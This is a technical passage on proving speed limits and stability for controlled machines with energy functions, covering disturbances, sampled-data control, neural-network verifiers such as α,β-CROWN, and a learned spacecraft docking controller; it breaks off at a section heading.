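The worst state on the boundary is the arm passing the horizontal on its way down at 4 rad/s. Gravity pulls it downwards with 9.81 N m and friction resists with 0.8 N m, so the motor must brake with at least 9.0 N m. A motor strong enough for the slow lift can do this, since holding the arm horizontal takes 9.81 N m. With a 2 N m motor, an arm falling at the speed limit would accelerate past it at any angle between about 17 and 163 degrees from the hanging position, whatever the controller commanded. Zanella and colleagues likewise state that their set is invariant only as long as some torque within the motors' limits satisfies the energy inequality.

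Functions that count part of the potential energy, such as the earlier one with a 40 percent share, fall between the total and the kinetic energy. With the same speed limit and friction, and a critical level of 8 in every case, the alternatives compare as follows:

| Share of potential energy counted | Speed allowed at the horizontal | Speed allowed at the top | Braking torque the motor must supply |
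|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | not in the set | not in the set | none |
| 40% | 2.9 rad/s | 0.6 rad/s | 5.3 N m |
| 20% | 3.5 rad/s | 2.9 rad/s | 7.2 N m |
| 0% | 4 rad/s | 4 rad/s | 9.0 N m |

Each successive row of the table allows more motion and requires a stronger brake. Below a share of about 41 percent, the set extends all the way round the circle and its boundary contains no state at rest, which removes the turning-point problem. Above that share, the controller must still apply one exact torque at the turning point. That torque is zero for the total energy and 2.9 N m for a share of 70 percent.

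Califano and colleagues compared limits on total energy and kinetic energy in simulations of a mass on a frictionless spring. When they limited total energy, the safety controller did nothing while the mass was inside the set, because the energy was already constant. When they limited only kinetic energy, the controller acted as a damper, and whether it acted no longer depended on the mass being inside the set alone. A slow mass may still need braking if the spring is about to release its energy.

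For many robot arms the problem is milder than for the pendulum, because their built-in control software already cancels gravity. *Limiting Kinetic Energy through Control Barrier Functions* describes experiments on such an arm, a seven-joint Franka Emika Panda, in which the researchers could set the gravity term to zero. The safety condition then only has to account for the power of the torques added to those that cancel gravity. But the motors still have to carry the arm's weight, so only the rest of their torque is available for braking.

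### Disturbances with a known bound

The analysis so far covers only the forces in the equations. A real machine is also subject to gusts, uneven loads and errors in the delivered torque. If these disturbances have a known bound, a set can still remain invariant, provided the energy would fall fast enough without them.

Li and colleagues give a theorem for models that advance in steps, $x_{k+1} = f(x_k, w_k)$, where $f$ includes the controller and $w_k$ is the disturbance at step $k$. Let $V$ be the energy function, $\rho$ the level and $\mathcal B$ the box in which the engineer checks the conditions. Suppose that for some $\kappa$ between 0 and 1, every state in $\mathcal B$ with $V(x) \le \rho$ and every possible disturbance satisfy

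$$V(f(x,w)) \le (1-\kappa)\,V(x) + \psi(w) \quad\text{and}\quad f(x,w) \in \mathcal B,$$

where the disturbance term $\psi(w)$ is never larger than a number $v$. If $v \le \kappa\rho$, a system that starts in $\mathcal B$ with energy at most $\rho$ stays there forever.

The proof takes one line. If $V(x_k) \le \rho$, then

$$V(x_{k+1}) \le (1-\kappa)\rho + v \le (1-\kappa)\rho + \kappa\rho = \rho,$$

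and the next state lies in $\mathcal B$ by assumption, so the same step applies again. At the boundary, the controller and friction together remove at least the fraction $\kappa$ of the level in each step, and the disturbance may put back no more than that.

The wheel shows how tight this can be. Let $J = 1$ kg m² and $b = 0.2$, let the controller brake with $u = -0.8\,\omega$, and let a disturbance torque $w$ act as well. In a model with steps of 0.1 s, the next speed is $0.9\,\omega + 0.1\,w$. The square of this weighted average is at most $0.9\,\omega^2 + 0.1\,w^2$, so

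$$V(x_{k+1}) \le 0.9\,V(x_k) + 0.05\,w_k^2.$$

Here $\kappa = 0.1$ and the level for 4 rad/s is 8 J. The disturbance term may therefore reach 0.8 J, which corresponds to a torque of 4 N m. This bound is exact, because a steady torque of 4 N m holds the wheel at 4 rad/s and a larger one pushes it past the limit.

Applying the inequality repeatedly shows that the energy falls towards $v/\kappa$, or below it, from any higher starting value within the set. If the disturbance torque on the wheel never exceeds 2 N m, this ratio is 2 J, and the wheel eventually slows to about 2 rad/s or less. *Reliably-stabilizing piecewise-affine neural network controllers* (2021) proves a similar result for neural-network controllers, showing that a disturbed system that starts in a larger sublevel set enters a smaller one in finite time and stays in it. The allowed disturbance grows with the level and shrinks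 as the energy function gets steeper. A steep learned function may therefore certify a large set, but only for small disturbances.

The continuous-time version of the theorem requires that, when nothing disturbs the system, the energy falls at a rate of at least $\kappa E$ for some positive $\kappa$. The pendulum's total energy fails this condition because it does not fall at turning points. The corrected function, which adds the term $0.05\,\omega\sin\theta$, meets the condition throughout the set.

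Invariance does not require the energy to decrease proportionally at every state. *Learning Neural Network Controllers with Certified Robust Performance via Adversarial Training* (2026) checks only that $V(f(x,w)) \le \rho$ for every state in the set and every disturbance within the bound, which allows the energy to rise at low levels. For continuous-time systems, *A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems* (2017) proves that the disturbance bound has to hold only at states on the boundary. The guarantee therefore holds even if disturbance estimates from data are wrong in the interior. Discrete-time models still need the bound in the interior, because a large disturbance there could push the state across the boundary in one step.

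All of these results hold only if the disturbance has a finite bound. Gaussian noise is unbounded, so no level satisfies the theorem. A person pushing the machine may also exceed any bound the engineer assumed.

### Controllers that act in steps

A digital controller measures the state every $T$ seconds, computes a torque and holds it until the next measurement. The 0.8 N m wheel is still safe under such a controller because its proof covers every torque the motor can deliver, but the 2 N m wheel is not safe. Suppose its controller brakes correctly at 4 rad/s but applies full torque at any lower speed, and measures the speed every 0.02 s. If it reads 3.99 rad/s, it applies full torque for another 0.02 s, and the wheel reaches 4.01 rad/s before the next measurement. The controller meets the boundary condition, but the wheel crosses the boundary between measurements. *Control Barrier Functions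 in Sampled-Data Systems* (Breeden, Garg and Panagou, 2021) makes the general point that satisfying a continuous-time safety condition only at the sampled instants does not guarantee safety.

Checking the next sampled state would catch this error, but it is not enough for every machine. A frictionless pendulum that swings through the bottom at 4.01 rad/s is slower just before and just after. If the controller samples it 20 times a second and it passes the bottom midway between two samples, both readings are just below 4 rad/s. A proof therefore has to cover the whole interval between samples, including the next sample.

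Tan, Daş and colleagues (2024), in *Zero-Order Control Barrier Functions for Sampled-Data Systems*, do both with one margin. In terms of energy, their condition ensures that the next sampled energy is at most $c - \delta$, where

$$\delta \ge G\,M\,T.$$

$G$ bounds the slope of the energy function and $M$ bounds how fast the state can move, so the energy changes by at most $GMT$ between any moment in the interval and its end. If the energy ends at least $GMT$ below the level, it never exceeded the level during the interval.

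For the 2 N m wheel with $J = 1$ kg m², the slope of the energy with respect to speed is at most 4, and the speed changes by at most 2.8 rad/s each second. Sampling every 0.02 s therefore requires a margin of 0.22 J below the 8 J level, so the permitted speed at the samples falls to 3.94 rad/s. Sampling every 0.001 s raises it to 3.997 rad/s.

This general bound can be very loose for a pendulum. With $b = 0.2$, a 2 N m motor and the same 0.02 s interval, it gives a margin of about 2.3 J for the total energy, because the energy function is steep near the turning points and gravity changes the speed quickly there. The power balance gives a margin of only 0.16 J, because only the motor can add energy, and it adds at most 2 N m times 4 rad/s, or 8 W, during the interval. The general bound is larger because it is computed as if the state moved in the direction of steepest energy increase, whereas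 gravity moves it along a curve of constant energy.

A controller that commands zero torque whenever it measures more than 7.84 J therefore keeps the sampled pendulum below 8 J. Zero torque is better than braking here because, if the arm reverses direction while the controller is holding a braking torque, that torque pushes with the motion and adds energy.

Breeden and colleagues reduce the margin for general systems by also bounding how fast the rate of change can itself change. If $\eta$ bounds the second derivative of the energy during an interval, it is enough that at each sample

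$$\dot E \le \frac{c - E}{T} - \frac{\eta T}{2}.$$

After a time $\tau$ within the interval, the energy has risen by at most $\dot E\tau + \tfrac12\eta\tau^2$, so by the inequality it is still at or below $c$. The energy may no longer rise once it is within $\tfrac12\eta T^2$ of the level. Halving the interval makes this layer a quarter as thick. For the 2 N m wheel sampled every 0.02 s, the layer is about 0.002 J thick. In simulations of a vehicle avoiding an obstacle and a spacecraft changing its orientation, Breeden and colleagues' methods completed tasks for which an earlier, larger margin had made the safety condition too strict.

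When the model advances in discrete steps, a proof covers only the states at those steps, so the engineer has to add a margin for the motion in between. The proof must also rule out a jump to states where nobody has checked the energy function. *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions* (2026) does this by surrounding the verified region with a shell and choosing a level below the lowest energy anywhere in the shell. A step that lowers the energy from below this level cannot land in the shell. The shell must also be thick enough that no single step can jump across it.

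An engineer can also accept a small overshoot and plan for it. *Sample-and-Hold Safety with Control Barrier Functions* (2023) proves, under some regularity conditions, that any chosen expansion of the safe set is invariant as long as the errors from sampling are small enough. The engineer can therefore set the level slightly below the critical one, so that even the expanded set contains no over-speed state. Such overshoots occur on hardware. Shaw Cortez and colleagues sent commands to a six-joint arm 500 times a second, and about 45 seconds into one run its state briefly left a set that they had proved invariant in continuous time. They attributed the breach to noise and sampling, and the controller returned the state to the set.

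## Checking a neural-network controller against the energy condition

The balanced wheel has only two states on its boundary, so evaluating the network at those two states is enough to check the third part of the proof. The pendulum's boundary is a curve, and the boundary for a machine with six state variables is a five-dimensional surface. No finite list of evaluations can cover either one.

Simulation does no better, because the sampled states of a run almost never lie exactly on the boundary, and a violation may occupy very little of it. If a network keeps applying a torque of 0.1 N m in the direction of motion near the pendulum's turning point, the energy condition fails over less than one degree of the swing. A fine grid would catch this and, for the pendulum, would take little computation. But a grid with 100 values per variable has 10,000 states in two dimensions and a trillion in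 six, and the condition could still fail between grid points.

The proof has to establish an inequality for all the states at once. Let $\pi(\theta,\omega)$ be the torque that the network outputs at a given state. For the pendulum's total energy, the inequality is

$$\omega\,\pi(\theta,\omega) - b\omega^2 \le 0.$$

The energy condition is an inequality that must hold at every state with energy exactly $c$, or throughout the set if the energy is to serve as a Lyapunov function. A neural network is a long formula made of additions, multiplications and a few simple functions, so a program can analyze the inequality directly.

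### Bounds over a box of states

The neural-network verifier α,β-CROWN tries to prove that a function $F$ is positive for every state in a box, meaning a range of values for each state variable. For the energy condition, $F$ is the rate at which the energy falls. Li and colleagues describe the verifier's method.

The user first writes $F$ as a *computation graph*, a sequence of elementary operations in which each result feeds into later ones. For example, the function $\mathrm{ReLU}(2x-1)+3$ consists of four operations: multiply by 2, subtract 1, apply ReLU, and add 3. ReLU, a common building block of neural networks, replaces negative numbers with zero. The graph for the energy condition contains the controller, the equations of motion and the energy function, so the program checks the closed loop rather than the network alone. In continuous time, the energy's rate of change also depends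 on the gradient of the energy function, so the program adds operations to the graph that compute this gradient by the chain rule.

Before trying to prove the condition, the program searches for a counterexample. It starts from a large batch of states in the box, moves each one in the direction that lowers $F$, and returns it to the box whenever a step takes it outside. The check ends if the program finds even one state where the condition fails.

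If the search finds nothing, the program computes a bound. It replaces every curved or kinked operation by two straight lines, one that never lies above it and one that never lies below. When the input $z$ of a ReLU ranges from −1 to 3, for instance,

$$\alpha z \le \mathrm{ReLU}(z) \le \tfrac34(z+1)$$

for any slope $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. When the range does not include zero on its inside, ReLU is itself a straight line there and the bound is exact. Sines and products have similar bounds.

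The program then works backwards from the output to the state variables, substituting these lines one operation at a time. For a lower bound on $F$, it uses the lower line where an operation enters with a positive coefficient and the upper line where the coefficient is negative. The outcome is a linear function of the state,

$$F(x) \ge a^\top x + b,$$

which is valid throughout the box. A linear function takes its minimum over a box at a corner, and the signs of the entries of $a$ identify that corner. If the value there is positive, the program has proved the condition for infinitely many states at about the cost of one gradient computation.

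Straight-line bounds are more accurate than ranges alone because they preserve how quantities depend on each other. Take the pendulum with $b = 0.2$, moving at between 2 and 4 rad/s, and suppose the network's torque there never exceeds 0.3 N m. The energy falls at a rate of at least 0.2 W at every one of these speeds. Ranges alone show only that it rises at a rate of at most 0.4 W, because they combine the most power the motor can add, $0.3 \cdot 4 = 1.2$ W at 4 rad/s, with the least that friction can remove, $0.2 \cdot 2^2 = 0.8$ W at 2 rad/s, although the pendulum can't move at both speeds at once.

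With straight-line bounds, the motor's power is at most $0.3\,\omega$. The friction term $-0.2\,\omega^2$ lies below each of its tangents, and the tangent at 2 rad/s is $0.8 - 0.8\,\omega$. The sum is at most $0.8 - 0.5\,\omega$, which is at most −0.2 W in this range, so the bound is exact. The choice of tangent matters, because the tangent at 3 rad/s gives a bound of exactly zero, which leaves no margin. The α in the program's name refers to its tuning of such free choices, including the slope $\alpha$ in the ReLU bound.

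### Splitting the box

The condition may still hold when a bound fails to prove it, so the program splits the box in two and bounds each half. This gives tighter bounds because a curve is closer to a straight line over a shorter range. In the example above, even the crude bound proves the condition after two splits. Between 3 and 4 rad/s, the energy falls at a rate of at least 0.6 W. Between 2 and 3 rad/s, the bound still allows the energy to rise at up to 0.1 W, but splitting this range in half shows that the energy falls at a rate of at least 0.05 W in one half and 0.35 W in the other.

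The simplest rule splits the longest side. Li and colleagues usually prefer a rule that multiplies each side's length by the size of its coefficient in $a$ and splits the side with the largest product, because the bound depends most on that variable. A graphics processor can handle tens of thousands of boxes at once. The program keeps searching for counterexamples in the smaller boxes, where they may be easier to find. It can also split on whether a neuron is active instead of splitting the state space.

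A check ends with one of three verdicts:

- *Verified*: the bounds prove the condition in every box.
- *Falsified*: the program has found a state that violates it.
- *Unknown*: the time or memory ran out first.

If the verdict is unknown, an engineer who does not want to accept a lower energy level can allow more time for the check, or change the controller or the energy function.

Since 2025, the α,β-CROWN developers have reduced the work further by cutting away parts of a box that the bounds have already settled. According to the team's description in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025), this more than halved both the number of subproblems and the running time on neural Lyapunov functions.

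### Turning a curved set into a box

The energy condition applies to a sublevel set, which has a curved edge, but α,β-CROWN accepts only boxes. Li and colleagues warn that checking the condition over a box around the set will often fail even when the energy function is valid, because the corners of the box contain states outside the set where the energy may well rise.

Their solution is to rewrite the condition as an either-or statement. "If the state is in the set, the energy falls" means the same as "either the state is outside the set, or the energy falls". The second form makes sense at every state in the box. For a model that advances in steps, with $g(x)$ the next state of the closed loop and $\mathcal B$ the box, the program checks for every $x$ in $\mathcal B$ that

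$$\big(V(g(x)) \le (1-\kappa)V(x) \ \text{ and } \ g(x)\in\mathcal B\big) \quad\text{or}\quad V(x) \ge \rho.$$

If this holds, the part of the box with energy below $\rho$ is invariant.

For continuous motion the statement has three alternatives:

$$\dot V(x) \le -\kappa V(x) \quad\text{or}\quad V(x) < c_1 \quad\text{or}\quad V(x) > c_2.$$

A second check is that at every state on the edge of the box, either the motion does not point outward or $V(x) > c_2$. If both checks succeed, the sets with levels $c_1$ and $c_2$ are invariant within the box, and every trajectory that starts in the larger set reaches the smaller one in finite time.

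The check needs an inner level $c_1$ because the energy and its rate of change are both zero at the target. Close to the target, the true margin is smaller than the error of almost any bound, so the program could split boxes there forever. Li and colleagues therefore choose a small $c_1$ to exclude only a small neighbourhood of the target. For a speed limit, the engineer can instead place $c_1$ just below $c_2$. The check then covers only a thin layer under the chosen level, and the controller may add energy below that layer, as the swing-up task requires.

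The program handles "or" by bounding all the alternatives at once, and a box passes as soon as the bounds show that one alternative holds throughout it. The program handles "and" by checking each part separately, and every part has to pass. Boxes wholly outside the set pass immediately because of their energy, whatever the network does there. Boxes that straddle the edge take the most work, since the program may have to split them until each piece satisfies one alternative throughout.

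### Two boxes for the pendulum

Consider again the pendulum with a limit of 4 rad/s, a level of 8 J and $b = 0.2$. The first box contains the states within 16 degrees of the bottom with $\omega$ between 3.9 and 4.0 rad/s. Suppose the bounds place the network's torque in this box between −1.2 and 0.3 N m. The motor then adds at most $0.3 \cdot 4.0 = 1.2$ W, and friction removes at least $0.2 \cdot 3.9^2 = 3.04$ W, so

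$$\dot E \le 1.2 - 3.04 = -1.84 \text{ W}.$$

The energy falls at every state in the box, both those above 8 J and those below, and the program can verify the box without splitting it. For a neighbouring box with $\omega$ between 4.1 and 4.2 rad/s, the program would not need the torque, because the kinetic energy alone is at least 8.4 J, which puts the whole box outside the set.

The second box lies near the turning point, with the arm between 79 and 80 degrees, $\omega$ between 0 and 0.1 rad/s, and the network's torque between 0.1 and 0.3 N m. The best upper bound on $\dot E$ is positive, so the program cannot prove the condition, and splitting the box will not help because it contains a real violation. At 0.1 rad/s and about 79.3 degrees, the arm has 8 J and lies on the boundary. The motor adds at least $0.1 \cdot 0.1 = 0.01$ W and friction removes only $0.2 \cdot 0.1^2 = 0.002$ W, so the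 energy rises at a rate of at least 0.008 W and the verdict is "falsified".

If the torque range had been −0.3 to 0.1 N m instead, the bounds alone would not have been enough, because the torque could either act with the motion and raise the energy or act against it and lower the energy. The program would then have had to split the box to narrow the range.

This is the harmless turning-point violation from the previous section, and the correction given there removes it without retraining. With the same torques, the function $V = E + 0.05\,\omega\sin\theta$ decreases at a rate of at least 0.4 W at every state in the second box.

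### Other methods of proof

Several older methods can prove the same inequalities. *Satisfiability modulo theories* (SMT) solvers take a logical formula about real numbers and search for values that satisfy it. The engineer has the solver search for a state inside the sublevel set at which the energy rises, and if the solver proves that none exists, the condition holds. The solver dReal, which control researchers often use, accepts nonlinear functions such as sine. It works with a small tolerance, so a counterexample it reports may satisfy the formula only approximately, but a result that no such state exists is a proof.

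*Mixed-integer programming* represents each ReLU exactly with an on-off variable. If a neuron has input $z$ between −1 and 3 and output $y$, the constraints

$$y \ge 0,\quad y \ge z,\quad y \le 3d,\quad y \le z + 1 - d,\quad d \in \{0,1\}$$

force $y$ to equal $z$ when $d = 1$ and zero when $d = 0$. An optimizer then looks for the worst state. In principle it may have to consider every combination of on and off, and each additional undecided neuron doubles their number. The equations of motion must also be piecewise linear, or the engineer has to approximate them. The pendulum's power $u\omega$, a product of two varying quantities, does not fit this form.

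*Sum-of-squares* methods apply to polynomials. A polynomial that can be written as a sum of squared polynomials is never negative, and searching for such a sum is a convex optimization problem. These methods can also represent ReLU exactly, since $y = \mathrm{ReLU}(z)$ holds if and only if $y \ge 0$, $y \ge z$ and $y(y-z) = 0$. Their main advantage is that they can search for the energy function itself, whereas α,β-CROWN checks one that somebody has already chosen or trained.

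In *Synthesis and SOS-based Stability Verification of a Neural-Network-Based Controller*, Detailleur, Wahby and colleagues (2025) applied this method to a physical robot, 14 cm tall, that balances on two wheels. Its state has four variables: the position and velocity of the wheels, and the angle and angular velocity of the body. The researchers started with a controller that solves an optimization problem at every step, which was too slow for the robot's onboard computer. They then trained a network with 38 ReLU neurons to imitate that controller, using about 2.3 million examples of its output.

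The proof required solving two optimization problems. The first was to find a function that decreases at every step from any state in a chosen ellipsoid. A state near the edge can still move to a lower value outside the ellipsoid, so the second problem was to find the function's largest sublevel set that fits inside it. Detailleur and colleagues repeated the procedure with larger ellipsoids until the first problem had no solution. The resulting set is smaller than the region where the original controller works, but they judged it large enough to be useful.

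The network was then compared with a standard linear controller in five robot runs on each of two tasks, standing still and following a moving target. When standing still, the network reduced the typical position error from 2.8 to 1.7 cm. It also moved the body more abruptly, and the largest error in angular velocity rose from 1.6 to 2.1 rad/s when standing still and from 1.6 to 4.5 rad/s when following the target. A stability certificate does not prevent abrupt motion, because it places no separate limit on speed.

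The proof applies to a linear model of the robot near its balance point. The model advances in steps of 0.01 s and ignores the play in the gears. The researchers could not have used the full equations in this form because they contain sines, which are not polynomials. The experiments are evidence that the model is good enough, but the proof does not cover the physical robot.

Li and colleagues argue that SMT, mixed-integer and sum-of-squares methods scale poorly, mainly because they make little use of graphics processors. They develop a rival tool, but results from the 2026 competition support their argument, since the best programs combined linear bounds with splitting on graphics processors. The approaches also overlap, because α,β-CROWN passes some problems on smaller networks to a mixed-integer solver, using its own bounds to narrow the search.

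### Training on counterexamples

A network that an engineer trains only to perform well will rarely satisfy the energy condition everywhere. In ordinary machine learning, a few errors on test data are acceptable, but here a single bad state defeats the proof. Researchers therefore use the verifier, or its search for counterexamples, during training:

1. Train the controller and the energy function on sampled states, with a penalty wherever the energy condition fails.
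2. Search the whole box for states that violate the condition.
3. Add those states to the training data and train again.
4. When the search finds no more violations, run the full verifier. If it returns a counterexample, go back to step 3.

This method is called *counterexample-guided inductive synthesis*. It focuses training on states that violate the condition, which random sampling tends to miss. However, it is not guaranteed to finish, because removing one violation can create another elsewhere. For the pendulum's total energy, it would probably never finish, because the violation at the turning point disappears only if the torque there is exactly zero.

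Li and colleagues report that the procedure typically needs a carefully designed starting point, and that the network it produces may satisfy the condition and still be hard to verify. Even when no search finds a counterexample, the linear bounds can be too loose to prove that the condition holds, and the verifier then has to split the state space into a very large number of boxes.

*Certified training* deals with the second drawback by training on the bounds themselves. The program divides the state space into boxes and computes a lower bound $\underline F_i$ for each box $i$. Training then reduces the average of

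$$\mathrm{ReLU}(-\underline F_i),$$

which is zero for a box whose bound is non-negative and grows with the size of the shortfall for the others. This works because the bound is a smooth enough function of the network's parameters for ordinary gradient methods. Where training cannot raise a bound above zero, the program splits that box and continues with the halves. A penalty on counterexamples can still be part of the objective.

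Li and colleagues report that, for a model of a quadrotor (a drone with four rotors) moving in a vertical plane, a network from certified training took a fifth as long to verify as one trained on counterexamples. This comparison covers only verification time, so it does not show that the controller flies better or has a larger certified set.

### Why the speed limit needs its own check

The training described so far requires a Lyapunov function to decrease but does not relate the function's value to speed. A verified sublevel set therefore guarantees that the machine eventually reaches its target, but it may exceed the speed limit on the way.

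The gap can be large. For the earlier quadratic function with the tilted ellipse, a verifier could correctly prove that the function decreases throughout its sublevel set at 16 under some controller, even though that set includes velocities up to twice the limit of 4 rad/s.

The containment check described earlier also takes an either-or form. For every state in the box, the program has to prove

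$$V(x) > c \quad\text{or}\quad |\omega| \le \omega_{\max}.$$

This statement is usually easier to check than the energy condition because it does not involve the controller network. If the check fails, the engineer lowers $c$. If the verifier has already shown that $V$ decreases throughout a larger set, the smaller set is also invariant and needs no new proof. But if it has checked only a thin layer under the old level, it must check a layer under the new one.

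Another option is to choose a box whose velocity bounds equal the speed limit. The box then contains no over-speed states, and the check at its edge ensures the speed limit holds. At every state on that edge, either the energy must be above the level or the controller must keep the speed from rising. This can certify a set that touches the speed limit over a range of angles, but the controller must brake at those states.

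For the two-wheeled robot, the second optimization problem already fits a sublevel set inside an ellipsoid. Adding a similar condition on the body's angular velocity would let it check that every state in the set is within the speed limit. When Mandal and colleagues verified a controller for a docking spacecraft, they included the unsafe states in the conditions on the energy function from the start.

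### What current verifiers can solve

The International Verification of Neural Networks Competition compares verifiers every year on the same problems and on hardware of equal cost. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) reports the latest results, including those for LSNC-ReLU, a test on Lyapunov functions. The test uses a quadrotor moving in a vertical plane, with six state variables. The whole problem, including the controller and the Lyapunov function, has only 275 parameters. In each of the 80 instances, the verifier must determine whether the stability condition holds in a randomly chosen ring between two levels of the Lyapunov function.

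| Program | Rings proved | Rings refuted | Rings left open |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 68 | 12 | 0 |
| Vibecheck | 68 | 12 | 0 |
| NNV | 0 | 9 | 71 |
| PyRAT | 0 | 8 | 72 |

α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck solved all 80 instances within the time limits, which total 0.6 hours, or about 27 seconds per instance. NNV and PyRAT found most of the counterexamples but proved none of the true statements, which is much harder because a proof must rule out every bad state rather than find one.

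The result is less impressive than it looks in the table, for two reasons. The α,β-CROWN team designed the test, and trained the controller and the Lyapunov function with the certified training method that makes networks easy to verify. The team also replaced the quadrotor's equations of motion with a small ReLU network that approximates them, so that the problem contains no sines or cosines. A proof for this approximate system is guaranteed to hold for the original equations only if someone also bounds the approximation error and treats it as a disturbance.

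A second test, cersyve, is closer to what a speed limit requires. It checks both containment and invariance over the whole state space, for control tasks with two to six state variables and networks of roughly 1,000 to 4,000 parameters. Three programs, α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck and NeuralSAT, solved all 12 instances, including six where the property held and six where it did not.

The number of state variables limits these methods much more than the size of the network does. In the same competition, α,β-CROWN verified all 18 instances for an image classifier with 138 million parameters. Each of those instances covers only small changes to one image, whereas an energy condition has to hold across a machine's whole operating range. Dividing each side of the box into 16 parts gives about 17 million boxes for six state variables, and about 70 million billion for a seven-joint robot arm with 14 state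 variables. The boxes do not all have to be this small, so the actual number can be far lower, but the competition's control problems have at most six state variables.

A guarantee also depends on the verifier being correct. Over the competition's regular track, α,β-CROWN solved more than 3,000 instances and received one penalty for an incorrect answer or a missing counterexample, in a test with deliberately hidden counterexamples. NeuralSAT received 94 such penalties. Vibecheck, written in two months with the AI coding assistant Claude Code, received none. Ladner and colleagues' long-term goal is for verifiers to output proofs of their positive verdicts, so that a separate, simpler program can check them.

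Rounding error is a subtler problem, because the mathematics behind a verifier assumes exact real numbers, while both the verifier and the controller compute with a limited number of digits. A condition that narrowly holds in exact arithmetic can fail when the network runs, or vice versa. The competition's earlier rules allowed small violations of the specification, so two contradictory verdicts on the same instance could both count as correct. Since 2026, a counterexample's input must satisfy the specification exactly. If its output satisfies it only to within 0.0001, the program still earns points, but the result no longer counts as evidence against another program's proof.

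For the pendulum, a tolerance of 0.0001 W is larger than the friction power at any speed below about 0.02 rad/s. Near the turning point, the result of a proof based on total energy would therefore depend on rounding error. Engineers can avoid this by requiring the energy to fall by a fixed margin well above that error. At the turning point, only the corrected function can meet this requirement.

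## A learned spacecraft controller verified against a velocity limit

Mandal and colleagues applied the whole argument to a spacecraft that must dock with another without exceeding a speed limit. They trained a neural-network controller by trial and error, with an energy function alongside it, and used a verifier to prove that the two together satisfy the conditions. They chose the task partly because existing methods had failed to verify a controller for it.

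### The docking task

A 12 kg spacecraft, the *deputy*, approaches a passive one, the *chief*, which circles the Earth. The model has two dimensions and puts the chief at the origin, with $x$ pointing away from the Earth and $y$ along the chief's direction of motion. The deputy's state consists of its position $(x, y)$ and its velocity $(\dot x, \dot y)$. Its thrusters supply forces $F_x$ and $F_y$ of up to 1 N in either direction. The equations of motion, which Clohessy and Wiltshire published in 1960, are

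$$\ddot x = 2n\dot y + 3n^2x + \frac{F_x}{m}, \qquad \ddot y = -2n\dot x + \frac{F_y}{m}.$$

Here $n = 0.001027$ rad/s is the rate at which the chief orbits the Earth, or one orbit in about 102 minutes. The terms with $2n$ are Coriolis forces, which appear because the coordinates rotate with the orbit. The term $3n^2x$ pushes a deputy that is above or below the chief further away.

These orbital terms are weak close to the chief. Full thrust along one axis accelerates the deputy at 0.083 m/s², about 200 times the Coriolis acceleration at a speed of 0.2 m/s. The deputy can accelerate from rest to 0.2 m/s in 2.4 seconds.

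The speed limit rises with the distance $r$ between the two spacecraft. The deputy's speed $v$ must satisfy

$$v \le 0.2 + 2nr.$$

The limit is 0.51 m/s at 150 m from the chief, 0.41 m/s at 100 m, 0.22 m/s at 10 m and 0.2 m/s at the chief. Dunlap, Hibbard and colleagues explain in *Comparing Run Time Assurance Approaches for Safe Spacecraft Docking* (2021) that a limit of this form forces the deputy to slow down on approach so it does not crash. *Run Time Assured Reinforcement Learning for Six Degree-of-Freedom Spacecraft Inspection* (2024) adds that such a limit reduces the risk if something on board fails.

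Hamilton, Dunlap and Hobbs (2024), in *Investigating the Impact of Choice on Deep Reinforcement Learning for Space Controls*, relate the slope of $2n$ to the ellipses on which a deputy can circle the chief with its thrusters off. Each ellipse is twice as long in $y$ as in $x$. The ratio of the deputy's speed to its distance from the chief is highest at the nearest point, where it equals $2n$. A smaller slope would forbid coasting on large ellipses, which Dunlap and colleagues recommend as parking orbits after a fault.

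The thrusters are easily strong enough to keep the deputy within the velocity limit. Dunlap and colleagues derive a formula for a thrust that is always sufficient, which gives about 0.03 N for a 12 kg deputy within 150 m of the chief. Whether the deputy stays within the limit therefore depends on the controller.

### What 4,000 simulated runs show

Before verification, Mandal and colleagues trained networks of several sizes and simulated each one 4,000 times. In each run, the deputy started at rest at a random position within 10 m of the chief along each axis and had up to 2,000 steps to dock.

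| Neurons in each hidden layer | Runs within the speed limit | Runs that docked | Average steps to dock |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 4 | 100% | 10% | 1,821 |
| 8, 8 | 11% | 100% | 389 |
| 16, 16 | 30% | 100% | 50 |
| 32, 32 | 5% | 100% | 59 |
| 64, 64 | 100% | 100% | 55 |
| 64, 64, 64, 64 | 100% | 99% | 58 |
| 200, 200 | 92% | 100% | 51 |

Almost every network learned to dock, but most broke the speed limit at least sometimes, even though the training reward penalized this. Size does not explain the differences, since the network with 200 neurons per layer did worse than the one with 64. The table gives only one result for each size, so it does not show how much the results depend on luck in training. The smallest network stayed within the limit in every run but seldom reached the chief, so a good safety figure means little without the docking figure.

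The network with 32 neurons per layer broke the limit in about 3,800 runs, so no guarantee can hold for it. The figures of 100 percent do not establish a guarantee either, because even if none of the 4,000 runs broke the limit, the true failure rate could be up to about 1 in 1,300 at 95 percent confidence. That estimate applies only to starts drawn in the same way, and none of these runs began with the deputy already moving.

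### The learned certificate

For the proof, Mandal and colleagues chose a controller with two hidden layers of 20 neurons. The energy function $V$, which they call a certificate, is a second network with two layers of 30. Its level is 1, and it has to satisfy three conditions:

1. $V \le 1$ at every initial state.
2. $V \ge 1.00001$ at every unsafe state.
3. From every state outside the goal with $V \le 1$, the next step lowers $V$ by at least $10^{-7}$.

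The goal is a square with 0.7 m sides around the chief. The unsafe set contains the states that are above the speed limit or too far from the chief. If the deputy starts with $x$ and $y$ both in $[-a, a]$, both must stay in $[-(a+1), a+1]$.

These conditions are the three parts of the energy argument, but the third is stronger, so they prove docking as well as safety. The deputy cannot cross the level, and it must eventually reach the goal because $V$ has a lowest value and cannot fall forever.

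A network trained on all three conditions at once often fails some of them, so the researchers wrapped it in a short program that fixes some values in advance. The program returns −10 for goal states and 1.2 for unsafe states, and calls the network only for the rest. Containment therefore holds by construction. The value of −10 helps near the chief, where an untrained network might give goal states a value above 1 and make the last step into the goal look like a rise in energy.

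The hard part of the safety proof remains after the values are fixed. When the verifier checks the third condition, it has to rule out every step from a permitted state to an over-speed state. Such a step now appears as a jump to 1.2.

The fixed values also show that the proof bounds docking time only very loosely. Its bound on the number of steps is the difference between 1 and the lowest value of $V$, divided by $10^{-7}$. With $V$ set to −10 on the goal, the bound is at least 110 million steps, or about three and a half years at one step per second. Most of the simulated networks needed fewer than 60 steps.

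### Training with the verifier

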